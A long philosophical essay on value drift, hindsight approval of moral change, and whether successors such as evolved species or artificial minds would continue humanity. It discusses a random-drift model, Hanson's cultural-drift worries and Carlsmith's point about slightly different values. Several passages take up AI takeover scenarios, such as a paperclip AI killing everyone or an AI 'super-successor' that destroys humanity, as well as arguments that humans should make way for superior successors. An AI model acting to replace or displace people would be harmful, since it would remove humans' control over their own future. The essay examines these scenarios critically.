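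On Sauer's account, the founders have a claim through the institutions they left behind. They set up the town meeting, and every later reform passed through it. But strangers can take over a meeting as easily as a charter and use it for purposes its founders would have hated. The founders could truthfully say they had contributed to the later improvements, though these might include changes they would not have regarded as improvements.

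On Kitcher's account, the founders have a better claim to the early reforms than to the late ones. When their children let other residents vote, they settled a grievance that the founders knew about and could have recognized as settled. But one reform can raise the question that the next one answers, and the tenth may deal with something that no founder would have seen as a problem.

Yudkowsky's standard is tied most closely to the founders, because it consists of their own wishes, corrected for ignorance and bad reasoning. Where those corrected wishes are definite, the founders can accept a change as an improvement by their own standards, even if it would have shocked them at the time. Closing the jail may be such a change. It is much less certain that they would have given up the belief that God called them there, since well-informed people who reason carefully still disagree about God.

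Even this standard does not supply something that persists through the change. A founder might be glad to learn that kind strangers would one day run the empty town exactly as she would have wished, just as a dying shopkeeper might be glad that an honest rival will serve her customers. But the founder would have no more reason to call this her own progress than the shopkeeper would have to call the rival's shop her own.

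## Drift and hindsight

When the farming town's last generation looks back over 250 years, it sees its ancestors' values coming steadily closer to its own. It would see much the same thing if the town's values had changed at random, so this apparent improvement is weak support for premise 5 of the argument from small steps.

### A town that changes at random

Suppose a town has 100 values, each a yes-or-no question such as whether people may work on a Sunday. In every generation someone picks one at random, and the town reverses its answer for no other reason.

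If a generation agrees with the founders on *A* values, the next draw has probability *A*/100 of picking one of these, in which case agreement falls by one. Otherwise it rises by one. The next generation's expected agreement is therefore *A* − *A*/100 + (100 − *A*)/100, or 0.98*A* + 1. Starting from 100, expected agreement after *t* generations is 50 + 50 × 0.98ᵗ. It falls towards 50, the average agreement between two lists filled in by coin tosses. The formula depends only on the number of generations between two states of the town, not on which came first.

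| Generation | Expected agreement with generation 0 | Expected agreement with generation 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 57 |
| 50 | 68 | 68 |
| 90 | 58 | 91 |
| 100 | 57 | 100 |

A woman in generation 100 who scores her ancestors by her own values gives about 57 to those a hundred generations back, 68 to those fifty back and 91 to those ten back. Progress seems to her to speed up, since scores rose by less than two points over the first ten generations and by nine over the last ten. A founder who scored his descendants by his own values would see a decline from 100 to 57. Both have calculated correctly, but neither can tell from the scores whether the town got better. People in generation 50 would also have seen progress up to their own time, and would have disapproved of the changes that followed.

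In hindsight, a town whose values really improved would look much the same as one whose values only drifted. We should expect growing agreement with the present in both cases, so finding it is almost no evidence of progress.

### Are we degenerates?

The researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks history contains both progress and drift. In his clearest cases of progress, societies began to treat some people better, as when they freed slaves. He asks whether it would be better for a slave to be free if freedom would benefit him and society would lose nothing. Armstrong thinks nearly everyone in history would have said yes. Defenders of slavery mostly claimed that some people were better off as slaves, which was almost always false, or that others gained enough from slavery to justify it.

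Other values have no such direction. Many people in the past would be horrified that we rarely see our second cousins and that we gossip about celebrities instead of our neighbours. They might grant that courts are fairer and more efficient than private revenge, but still ask how free men became so meek that they let officials defend their honour. Armstrong also mentions opposed virtues, such as pride and humility, or honesty and tact. Cultures balance these differently, and he sees no reason to think the balance is improving rather than drifting. Our descendants will probably be degenerate by some of our values, as we are by some past ones.

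"Degenerate" may be the wrong word. If no balance between honesty and tact is better than another, descendants who prefer a different one are different from us, not worse. Armstrong replies that by degeneration he only means that values move away from ours, and that progress includes other people's values moving towards ours. On that definition, though, the random town makes progress, since each generation can look back and see earlier values moving towards its own.

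His treatment of slavery is also too quick. Before the American Civil War, secessionists told white Southerners who owned no slaves that they would lose their rank if slavery were abolished. Anyone who valued that rank for its own sake was not simply mistaken about the facts. He could have answered yes to Armstrong's question, which is only about what is better for the slave, and still denied that the slave's good mattered as much as his own rank.

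### Does drift destroy morality?

*Value Deathism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if future people act on values other than ours, the future will be worse by our values than it could have been, whether the change is sudden or gradual. It quotes the economist Robin Hanson as saying that such a change would be "ok (if not ideal)", since our values have also moved away from our ancestors'. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel likewise expected human values to keep evolving. The post compares their attitude to deathism, in which people who believe they can't avoid death often persuade themselves that death is good, and argues that value change can be harmful even if it is just as hard to prevent.

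Critics answered that such a future would be worse by the old values but better by the new ones, so anyone who calls it worse must say by whose values. The reply was that "our values" means the standards we have now, regardless of who is alive later.

The two sides then disagreed about whether drift destroys morality or merely changes it. On the stricter view, drift means forgetting which changes count as improvements. Morality can still develop without drifting, because our present standards already favour some kinds of development. A critic asked whether the change from our ancestors' values to ours was drift in this sense, since people at each step made changes they believed were improvements. The critic added that a future that falls short of our ideals could still be better than the present by our own values, because other things will have changed too.

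The critic is right that a change can fall short of an ideal and still be an improvement. But people's belief in each step is weak evidence that it was one, since every Gandhi who took a pill thought he was making a good bargain. Hanson's comparison with our ancestors has a similar weakness. We find it acceptable that our values departed from theirs, but we are judging by the values that replaced theirs, and generation 100 of the random town would be just as comfortable with its own history.

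### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson has since become much more worried. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says he thinks cultures evolve by natural selection, much as species do. He pictures cultures as a cloud of points, and the ways of life that thrive as a region that moves when circumstances change. The cloud survives only if some of its points stay inside the region. This is easier when there are many cultures, harmful customs soon ruin those who adopt them, circumstances change slowly, and the cultures themselves don't drift much.

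On Hanson's account, all of these conditions held in 1700. Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities, each with about a thousand people, lived close to starvation. Neighbours would soon absorb a village that adopted a harmful marriage custom. The world economy took about a thousand years to double, and most people tried to live as their parents had. Since then, states have forced the villages into one or two hundred nations, and the world's elites now share nearly a single culture. The economy doubles in less than twenty years. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Hanson as adding that wealth, health and peace keep cultures from dying, while people admire activists who push for big cultural changes that have little to do with survival.

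Hanson thinks that technology and business practices still evolve well, because one firm can try something new without waiting for everybody else. He worries about norms that a whole society shares. He takes falling birth rates as the main symptom, and predicts that population and innovation will shrink until insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, replace today's dominant culture.

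He also explains why people seldom notice the danger. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he points out that a change of values usually ends a fight between factions, and that the winners then celebrate and explain why everyone should be pleased. The random town's history looked like progress even though the town had no winners, and in a real society the people who fought for the present values also teach the history.

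Hanson uses "drift" for any cultural change that neither comes from selection nor follows an evolved way of responding to circumstances, so the term apparently has to cover changes that people made for good reasons. When the clerk read out the jail's records and the meeting voted to free the debtors, nothing ensured that the vote would help the town survive, so it could be drift in his sense. His argument therefore shows, at most, that our ancestors' reasons for changing their values had little to do with what keeps a culture going, not that they had no reasons.

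It is also unclear from whose standpoint cultural drift is bad. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish replace modern liberal culture, selection is working as it should. Hanson replied that his readers value things that would be lost, just as Romans who loved their culture had reason to stop a Christian one from replacing it. That is a fair answer, but it makes survival a means to keeping what we value, so a change that helped our culture survive by destroying those things would be no gain. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* finds something circular here, because Hanson wants to protect parts of our culture from selection but also blames our resistance to selection for endangering that culture.

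The forecast is open to doubt too. It relies on economic models in which innovation depends on population size. Charles Jones, whose paper Hanson cites, says his results are not a forecast. Boyd, who studies cultural evolution, thinks that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation depend less on population size. He would worry more about a world of 100,000 people than one of billions. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

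Even if Hanson is right about all of this, being adaptive is not a moral standard. A kingdom that lives by slave raids can spread for centuries. Selection in 1700 would have worked against anything that weakened a village, including kindness such as sharing its grain with refugees. Reformers do have a moral reason to ask whether their society will survive a reform, because a culture that has died out can't treat anyone well. But whether the reform is just is a separate question.

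### Replies to the argument from hindsight

There may be better evidence of progress, which doesn't depend on the values that won.

Some changes corrected a factual error. For example, the belief that most of the jailed debtors were hiding money was false regardless of anyone's values. Similarly, the imaginary church that turned against slavery removed a contradiction among teachings that its slaveholders also accepted. Such corrections rarely resolve the whole disagreement, since a founder could learn that the debtors were honest and still want to jail them as a warning to others.

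Other changes had the support of people who had lived under both arrangements. Some of the town's church members had voted in meetings that excluded their neighbours and later voted beside them. If nearly all of them preferred the open meeting, their preference was based on experience of both. But people become attached to the lives they end up with. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman 2015) discusses a similar objection to relying on what parents say about parenthood, namely that they are glad their own children exist. Evidence from people who moved in opposite directions would help show whether attachment explains their preferences. If those who left a town with a debtors' jail for one without were relieved, and those who moved the other way wanted the jail closed, attachment to the later home could not explain both reactions.

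A third reply, from Armstrong, is that some changes benefited people by standards those people already held. The jailed debtors, for example, wanted to go home. Many people from the past might approve of other changes too. Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases a conversation in which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Hanson that average ancient Greeks or Egyptians would soon see the good in longer lives and less disease, and would on reflection endorse most of our attitudes. Someone who worshipped Apollo for practical benefits would stop if he learned that worship no longer brought any.

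Hanson replied by listing things ancient visitors would miss, including their gods, respect for elders and devotion to family. He said most people did not think of their attitudes to marriage or children as means to anything else. He is probably right about that, so a visitor might admire the hospitals and still be disgusted by how people speak to their parents.

### What would separate guided change from drift?

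Reversals are one sign of drift that people can detect without relying on modern values. Over 100 generations, the random town would change its mind at least once on about 63 of its 100 values, and about 20 of those would end up where they began. A town that corrected its mistakes and remembered its reasons would seldom return to a value it had rejected.

Societies that have lost contact with one another provide another test. Two towns that began with identical values, and whose values then changed at random, would agree on only about 57 of them after fifty generations without contact. If isolated towns began with very different values and moved towards the same ones, chance would be a poor explanation.

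But a change can have a direction without a good reason for it. The families who gradually stopped seating travellers at their table never reversed course, and several towns could lose the same custom if they all grew richer and busier. Societies can also converge because they copy a powerful neighbour. If Hanson is right about the elite monoculture, we now have few independent cases to compare.

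So we also need evidence about causes. If reasons guided a change, it should tend to follow new evidence or a new argument, and people who had heard the argument should have changed their minds sooner than similar people who hadn't. At least some should have accepted it against their own interests. Hanson doubts that much of history looks like this. In Lantz's paraphrase, he says that arguments rarely change values, and that people mostly go along with a changing world. The history of slavery seems to support him, since people knew arguments against it long before steam engines made forced labour less important to wealth. But when a reform comes to require less sacrifice, people can also start to act on an argument they had never managed to answer. To tell which of these happened, a historian would have to find out whether people already found the argument persuasive while slavery was still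 profitable.

The farming town's ten changes would probably not all get the same verdict. Facts and the debtors' own wishes support the closing of the jail, while the move from quiet Sundays to dancing might be only a change of taste.

### Approval after the fact

The last generation may say it needs no such evidence, because it is glad about how things turned out. People often reason this way about their own lives. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She knows that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and this seems a good reason to believe she should.

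The same reasoning can go badly wrong. A girl of fourteen knows that if she has a child now, she will love the child and be glad she had it. Harman thinks she should still wait. If she does, she will probably have a different child in her twenties and be glad of that instead, so her later gladness would support either choice. But the choices aren't equally good, because her life will go much better if she waits.

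Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should have a preference now if she reasonably expects that she will reasonably have it in the future, and that she will then be no worse placed to know the facts or judge their value. Harman thinks this is false because love can make a preference reasonable. A mother can reasonably prefer the world that contains her child, even if she admits that things would have gone better had she waited. Before the child exists, she can't yet love the child in this way, so she lacks that reason.

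Later gladness about a choice is good evidence for it when the choice's merits explain the gladness, as they do with the paper. It is poor evidence when it comes from attachment to someone, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Stronger gladness is not necessarily better evidence. Harman imagines a mother of four who can barely cope and knows she should not have a fifth child. If she had the child, she would be far gladder of it than she would be of her prudence if she did not.

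Harman's example of joining the Army Reserves is the closest to the town's case. Someone who now likes challenging authority knows that the army would make her obedient and that she would come to value obedience. Harman denies that this gives the person a good reason to join. The town's heirs are like the obedient soldier looking back on her decision to join. If the town had kept its jail, a different last generation would presumably be glad that it had.

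*Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) extends the point to choices that people make for others. Howard retells a supposedly true story about an old clown from the Fratellini family, who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted his son's approval, but that approval would not have justified breaking his legs. Howard argues that a parent has to consider the attitudes the child would have in every relevant possible future, not just in the one the parent is about to bring about. In a future where his legs were never broken, the son would presumably have been appalled by the plan.

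The philosopher R. Jay Wallace goes further, arguing that people may be unable to regret even what they know was wrong. In *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), he describes regret in its purest form as a preference that the past had been otherwise, and affirmation as a preference that it had not. When we are attached to someone or something, we are committed to affirming both the object of our attachment and whatever was historically necessary for it to exist. A young mother who loves her child is therefore committed to affirming her decision to conceive, but this does not make the decision justified, even in hindsight.

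The commitment extends beyond a person's own choices. People who love expensive pursuits are committed to affirming the unjust conditions that made those pursuits possible. Wallace calls this the bourgeois predicament. He adds that, for all we know, our attachments also commit us to affirming atrocities without which the people we love would never have been born. He calls this conclusion a modest form of nihilism.

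Suppose a woman in the town's last generation descends from a couple who met while visiting relatives in the debtors' jail. On Wallace's account, her love for her children commits her to affirming the jail, which she thinks was monstrous. One can resist this by denying that love involves what *Can We Intend the Past* describes as something like a willingness to bring about whatever was necessary for the loved one to exist. She might be glad that her children exist and still say that she would never have built the jail. But if Wallace is right, she affirms the worst parts of the town's history as well as the best, so her affirmation can't be evidence that the history was an improvement.

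### Whose approval counts?

The earlier party's approval avoids this problem because later attachments have not yet formed. The later party, however, knows what the new life is like. Requiring both to approve does not reliably combine these advantages, because each test fails in some cases.

| Who has to approve | What speaks for asking them | A case that defeats the test |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier party | The change has not yet shaped their judgement | The founders would have approved of making their ten convictions impossible to doubt, and refused to let daughters choose their husbands |
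| The later party | They have lived with the result | The old clown blesses the father who broke his legs |
| Both | Each can catch mistakes that the other misses | A town is glad to lose its scruples about a neighbour's water |

In the last case, a town feels obliged to leave half of its river's water to a village downstream. The residents find the duty a burden and wish they could stop caring about it. Over three generations, their descendants stop caring and take all the water. The first residents would have welcomed the change and the last are pleased with it, but the village's fields dry up.

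The test left out the villagers, who had the most to lose. Requiring everyone affected to approve would protect them, but it would also let any slaveholder veto abolition. Asking why people approve is more useful. The descendants who took the river gain from having lost their scruples, so their approval is easy to explain even if the change was bad. Self-interest makes it harder to explain why a widow who lost her farm because a borrower never repaid her still votes against reopening the jail.

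## Successors: continuation or replacement

The founders of the farming town and their last heirs shared no convictions, but both were humans who got hungry, raised children and grew old. More distant descendants might differ from us in these ways too. People could alter their genes until their descendants belonged to another species, or build artificial minds that outlived their makers. Whether humanity would continue in such successors depends partly on what "humanity" means.

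### What "humanity" names

Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, begins with the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings. She then imagines three disasters that leave people alive. The first leaves perhaps a single man and woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. In the second, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In the third, everyone lives a wretched life, for example under a totalitarian world government. She expects many readers to feel that humanity has ended in these cases, although *Homo sapiens* has not.

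If "humanity" means what people can do and enjoy, such as reasoning, making art and living well together, then humanity could outlast every human being. If people copied their minds into machines that went on doing science and enjoying their lives, nothing in that definition would have ended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts this and defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. Toby Ord, who also writes about threats to humanity's future, would extend the word to any new kind of moral agent we create. He also describes people's cooperation as forming "something greater than ourselves", which comes close to treating humanity as a project that people carry on together.

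Finneron-Burns prefers a definition that requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. To explain why bodies matter, she borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It may make no difference from the point of view of the universe which species composes symphonies, but it can still matter to us that human beings do, because we feel kinship with our own kind. On her account, a future with intelligent machines and no people is no better than human extinction.

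Kinship explains why people might want human successors, but it doesn't show how far that feeling should extend. The town's founders felt closer to fellow church members than to other residents, and could have used that to justify keeping the vote to themselves. Finneron-Burns would need to explain why kinship should extend to the whole species but no further.

### Three kinds of extinction

*AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction happens if our species dies out forever and leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if we leave successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

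If genetically altered people formed a new species and the last unaltered people then died out, the extinction would be terminal but not final. The same would be true if an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips killed everyone for their atoms, because the AI would be a successor. Torres calls the AI case "a technological case of parricide". Anyone who thinks a universe full of paperclips contains nothing of value would also consider it a normative extinction.

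Torres uses these distinctions to criticize transhumanists, who want to use technology to turn people into something better, and several related movements. Torres argues that their warnings about "human extinction" mislead the public, because these groups would not mourn our species if the right successors took over. Bostrom writes that a change of species "need not be in any sense a catastrophe", though he adds that this depends on what we change into. So two people who both say they oppose human extinction can want opposite futures.

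Normative extinction is not quite the same as replacement. If kind and wise beings from another planet settled on an empty Earth, they might have everything that successors ought to have, but like the strangers who moved into the town after the plague, they would carry on nothing of ours. People also disagree about what successors ought to have. A founder of the farming town who thought belief in God was indispensable could say that the town had undergone normative extinction if her descendants still lived there but no longer believed.

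### Evolving into another species

A species can also disappear without early deaths or an invasion. Biologists often place two populations in one species if their members can have children together. Suppose, to simplify, that two people who met could have children together only if they were born fewer than 10,000 generations apart. Generation 1 would then belong to the same species as generation 9,000, and generation 9,000 to the same species as generation 18,000, but generation 1 would not belong to the same species as generation 18,000. Every mother would still belong to the same species as her child. The town's ten convictions followed the same pattern, with shared belief in place of fertility.

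A species that evolved from ours might be unable to read what we wrote, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. Finneron-Burns is too hopeful in supposing that such a species would probably have greater capacities, so that few scholars of existential risk would regret the change. She herself mentions Bostrom's scenario in which people evolve to be very numerous and unintelligent.

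Her own definition is awkward here, because if humanity requires human bodies, it ends somewhere in the middle of this series, among parents and children who notice nothing unusual about one another. Kinship can't show where humanity ends, since every generation feels kinship with the next.

### A duty to make way

Some people would like to hasten such a change. Rueda, in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, sets out a case for doing so and then rejects it. The case starts from Julian Savulescu's principle that people who are going to have a child should choose, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Most people want humanity to go on having descendants. If posthumans, beings far healthier, cleverer and happier than us, would have better lives than human children, the same principle seems to imply that humanity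 should have posthuman descendants. Rueda calls this duty the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity.

For someone who cares impartially about well-being, the duty could include ending our own species. Suppose each posthuman enjoys twice as much well-being as the average person. Six billion posthumans would then enjoy more in total than ten billion people, and could do so for millions of years. The philosopher Derek Shiller similarly argues that if artificial creatures would have much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction and leave them the planet's resources.

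Rueda raises three objections. First, many people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably have to live side by side, and one group might dominate the other. Second, the programme would burden many generations for the sake of beings who might never exist, since an asteroid or a nuclear war could end it halfway. Third, we do not know what posthumans would value, so a future designed to please them might not suit them. Bostrom himself compares our ability to imagine their lives to a chimpanzee's ability to imagine ours.

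A defender of the duty could answer the first two objections by imagining a cheap, quick change that everybody wanted. The third objection is harder to answer, and it leads to another that Rueda mentions. Posthumans who were dissatisfied with their own well-being might seek their own extinction to make room for a still better species. The principle would seem to require this of them and then of each species after them, so that no species could ever decide its life was good enough to keep.

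*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) suggests a more basic reason to reject the duty. It separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. Further-loss views add the loss of everything the future would have contained. Pro-extinctionist views hold that our absence would be better than our presence. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications. On that view, posthumans who never exist lose nothing, so their possible happiness gives us no duty to make way for them.

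Rueda's principle depends on something like a further-loss view, on which the absence of happy beings counts as a loss. But the equivalence view has a drawback too. If everybody freely decided to have no children and left the Earth to machines, an equivalence theorist would have no objection, though many people would find that a sad end.

Their sadness may come from particular attachments. Handfield's *A good exit* argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial ones, which arise from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. It also argues that impartial reasons will eventually favour a quicker end, so those generations may face a tragic choice. This explains why someone could reasonably refuse to make way for happier strangers, but not which successors count as strangers, since she might also love a grandchild whose genes her children had altered.

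### Conditions on succession

Parents often think of their children as continuing them whatever the children believe, so biological descent is one possible condition for continuation. The philosopher Johann Frick, whom Finneron-Burns discusses, imagines generations that each descend from the one before but start from scratch, without knowing that any earlier one existed. Frick thinks that much of what we mean by humanity would be lost in this case. A celibate monastery can continue without biological descent, because its monks can hand down the same rule and prayers for a thousand years by teaching novices. Teaching is still a causal link, and every continuation may need one. People on another continent who happened to invent the same rule would not be continuing the monastery.

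Successors can keep a community's values and still replace it. Suppose that invaders admire a town's laws, drive out the people who made them, and then live by every one, keeping them better than the refugees' own children do. The invaders have still replaced the town, because part of what mattered to the townspeople was that they and their children would live there under those laws. By contrast, the islanders who changed their minds about selling land continued their community even though they gave up a central belief.

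An acceptable handover does not guarantee continuation. Suppose a village with no young people sells all its houses, at a good price, to a company that builds holiday resorts. Everyone understands the contract and leaves content, but the village no longer exists. A successor can also continue something he had no right to take over. Suppose a boatbuilder's younger son forges his father's will and cheats his sister out of the yard, then spends forty years there building his father's boats in his father's way.

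People can also be wrong about their successors. A printer with failing sight leaves his workshop to a man he takes for his long-lost son, and the impostor turns it into a gambling house. A doctor sees nothing of himself in his daughter and disowns her because she treats wounded soldiers from an enemy town. She reminds him that he taught her to treat whoever is ill.

Treating those who remain fairly is also separate from continuing what they valued. Newcomers might give the last old villagers warm houses, good doctors and a vote, but take no interest in anything the villagers cared about. Torres imagines posthumans who let the remaining humans live with them as our dogs live with us. The reverse also happens when young weavers preserve every technique of their craft but leave the old masters who taught them to beg.

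These cases involve two complaints against successors. One is that they carry on too little of what mattered, which depends on descent and values. The other is that they wronged those before them, which depends on how the handover happened and how they treat the survivors. The forger carries on enough of what mattered but wronged those who came before. The resort company did not wrong its predecessors, but it carries on too little of what mattered to them. Recognition is fallible evidence on both points.

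The table applies the conditions to children who grow up in a town, converts who keep a church going after its founding families die out, conquerors who have just seized a town, a species that changes over thousands of generations, and artificial minds that people build.

| Successor | Causal descent | Inherited values | Acceptable handover | Recognition by those succeeded | Fair treatment of those who remain |
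|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | By birth and upbringing | Many, with changes | Usually, as parents retire or die | Usually | Usually |
| Converts | By teaching | Most, since these are why they joined | Yes, if they joined freely | Yes, from the members who admitted them | Yes, if they care for the old members |
| Conquerors | None beyond what they copy | Few at first | No | No | Seldom |
| A slowly altered species | By birth | Fewer with each age | Nobody decides, but nobody forces the change | Only between generations that overlap | Usually, between generations that overlap |
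| Artificial minds | By design, and by learning from human work | Depends on what their makers give them | Depends on who decides, and whether people can stop it | Disputed | Depends on their conduct |

The artificial minds differ from the other successors because few of their entries follow from what they are. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) describes close to the most favourable case. People facing slow extinction from a worsening climate or incurable viruses create artificial "heirs" with the best human qualities, so that some of the value of human life survives them. These heirs displace nobody, because their makers are dying out anyway.

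Lavazza and Vilaça ask that successors be at least sentient or rational. The "or" matters because a machine might reason well and feel nothing, and many of the people Torres criticizes would see no value in a world of such machines. Lavazza and Vilaça also allow that an AI that destroyed humanity might count as a "super-successor", since people made and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother Abel and had both good and bad descendants. The comparison shows how little descent guarantees, because looking only at descent ignores the killing.

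### Possible, recognised and realised successors

In the disputes above, people often mix up whether a successor could continue someone, whether anyone accepts that it does, and whether it exists at all. Shkrob (2026), in *A Structural Framework for Succession*, offers a mathematical language that separates four such questions. Suppose a teacher dies and two former pupils could carry on her school.

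- Which continuations does our description admit? We might track her method, her building or both.
- Which later things are compatible with descent from the earlier ones? Both pupils learned the method.
- Which does somebody recognize? The trustees name one pupil as head.
- Which are realized? The new head may never open the doors.

For a change *f*, Shkrob writes *R*(*c*) for the set of later items that could descend from an earlier item *c*. Along a given history, *c* is dead if this set is empty at some stage, preserved if it has exactly one member at every stage, and diluted if it is never empty but has several members at some stage. The possible descendants of *c* after two changes are whatever the second change makes of the results of the first, so a dead line stays dead. If people later revive a forgotten custom from a book, we must either redraw the history so that the book carries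 the custom or count the revival as a new beginning.

The main result is that if two descendants can be swapped without altering anything else in the description, any rule that uses only the description must treat them alike. It can accept both, reject both or leave both undecided, but it cannot choose one. Shkrob gives an example from algebra. The expression *x*² + 1 does not factor over the real numbers, but over the complex numbers it factors into (*x* − *i*)(*x* + *i*). Exchanging *i* and −*i* everywhere leaves the algebra unchanged, so there is no algebraic way to single out one of them as "the" square root of −1.

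Parfit's division is a case of this kind if the two patients are exactly alike. If someone insists that only one of them can inherit the original person's house, the rule for choosing must rest on something other than continuity, such as a will that names the patient in the left-hand bed. The case of the two congregations in Plymouth is different because we can tell them apart. But as Shkrob points out, finding a difference by describing them in more detail does not by itself justify using that difference to decide.

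Shkrob's motivating cases are AI systems that people retrain or copy. If operators copy an AI agent that has permission to act for someone, both copies may keep the original's honesty, but the permission may cover only one of them. Whether a successor keeps a trait is a separate question from whether it inherits an office, and this is also true of churches and nations.

The framework supplies no criterion of its own, so we cannot use it to determine whether artificial minds would continue humanity. It also assumes that whether one item survives a change does not depend on which others are present. That assumption may fail for the farming town, where several convictions may have rested on one of the others. Shkrob proposes treating such a combination as a single item, but whoever describes the town must then know in advance which convictions depend on one another.

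### The dispute over artificial successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Torres quotes, cheerfully expected humanity to be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Robin Hanson is also fairly relaxed about artificial descendants, although he worries a great deal about cultural drift. He points out that even without AI, our biological descendants' values would move away from ours until we found them very strange. AIs would be descendants too, made by people and shaped by human culture. He sees no good reason to have a special fear of AIs if we accept strange biological descendants.

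Some critics answer that they do not endorse ordinary drift either, and that expecting it does not mean agreeing to let someone deliberately replace humans with machines. Hanson's best reply is that his claim is only comparative. If drift is the problem, it is a problem whether the heirs are human or machine, and people who fear only the machines are reacting to something other than drift. Few of these critics would give their great-grandparents a veto over their own values, so they need to explain why they should have one over a machine's.

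Another answer is that it matters how successors take over. Daughters who argue their parents out of a belief leave the parents alive and able to argue back. An AI that killed everyone would be just as much our descendant, but no one would be left to argue with it. A defender of Hanson can reply that this is an objection to violence, which human heirs have often used too, and that we could forbid it to humans and AIs alike. That reply is fair, but it makes the comparison with human heirs reassuring only if we could enforce the ban against beings much more powerful than ourselves.

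Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, argues that no generation has chosen its future. The first farmers did not choose to have kings and tax collectors, and the town's founders did not choose Sunday dancing. If so, people who fear losing control of the future to AIs may fear losing something that nobody has ever had. But control comes in degrees. A founder could not decide what her great-grandchildren would believe, but she could teach her son, and he could teach his. People have reason to keep this partial influence even if they can't have full control. Garfinkel's point is stronger against those who want full control, since they would come close to the position that C. S. Lewis feared.

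In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith examines an assumption behind many fears of AI. Writers such as Yudkowsky have argued that an extremely powerful being with values only slightly different from ours could create a future with almost nothing in it that we care about. Carlsmith observes that humans also differ from one another. If small differences matter so much, then a neighbour with unlimited power might be as alien to us as the AI, and so might our own later selves, whose values will have changed. He asks why this mistrust should apply to AIs but not to humans, though he does not conclude that AIs are harmless.

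As a simple model, suppose a woman scores a world by multiplying the amount of beauty in it by the amount of friendship, and there are 100 units of resources to divide between them. Her best world has 50 of each and scores 2,500. A neighbour who cares a little more about beauty chooses 60 and 40, which she scores at 2,400, only 4 per cent lower. A machine that values beauty, as she does, but places no value on friendship chooses 100 and 0, which she scores at zero.

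So someone who fears AIs more than people can reply to Carlsmith that people mostly give different weights to the same things, while an AI might leave one out. Yudkowsky likewise appeals to the psychology that humans share. But people leave things out too, as the heirs of the town's founders left out worship. If the founders had scored a town by multiplying its worship, food and kindness together, their heirs' godless town would have scored zero. That seems too harsh even for the founders. If they would have given some credit for the food and the kindness, they were not simply multiplying, and then a machine that lacked one of our values might not ruin everything either.

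Power matters here as much as values. If the machine controls only ten of the 100 units and spends them all on beauty, the woman can put 40 of her 90 into beauty and 50 into friendship, and the world still scores 2,500. Neighbours can correct for one another in this way, but successors, whether grandchildren or machines, eventually control all 100 units. The woman can then no longer make up for what they neglect, and the friendship in their world will depend on whether she persuaded any of them to care about it.
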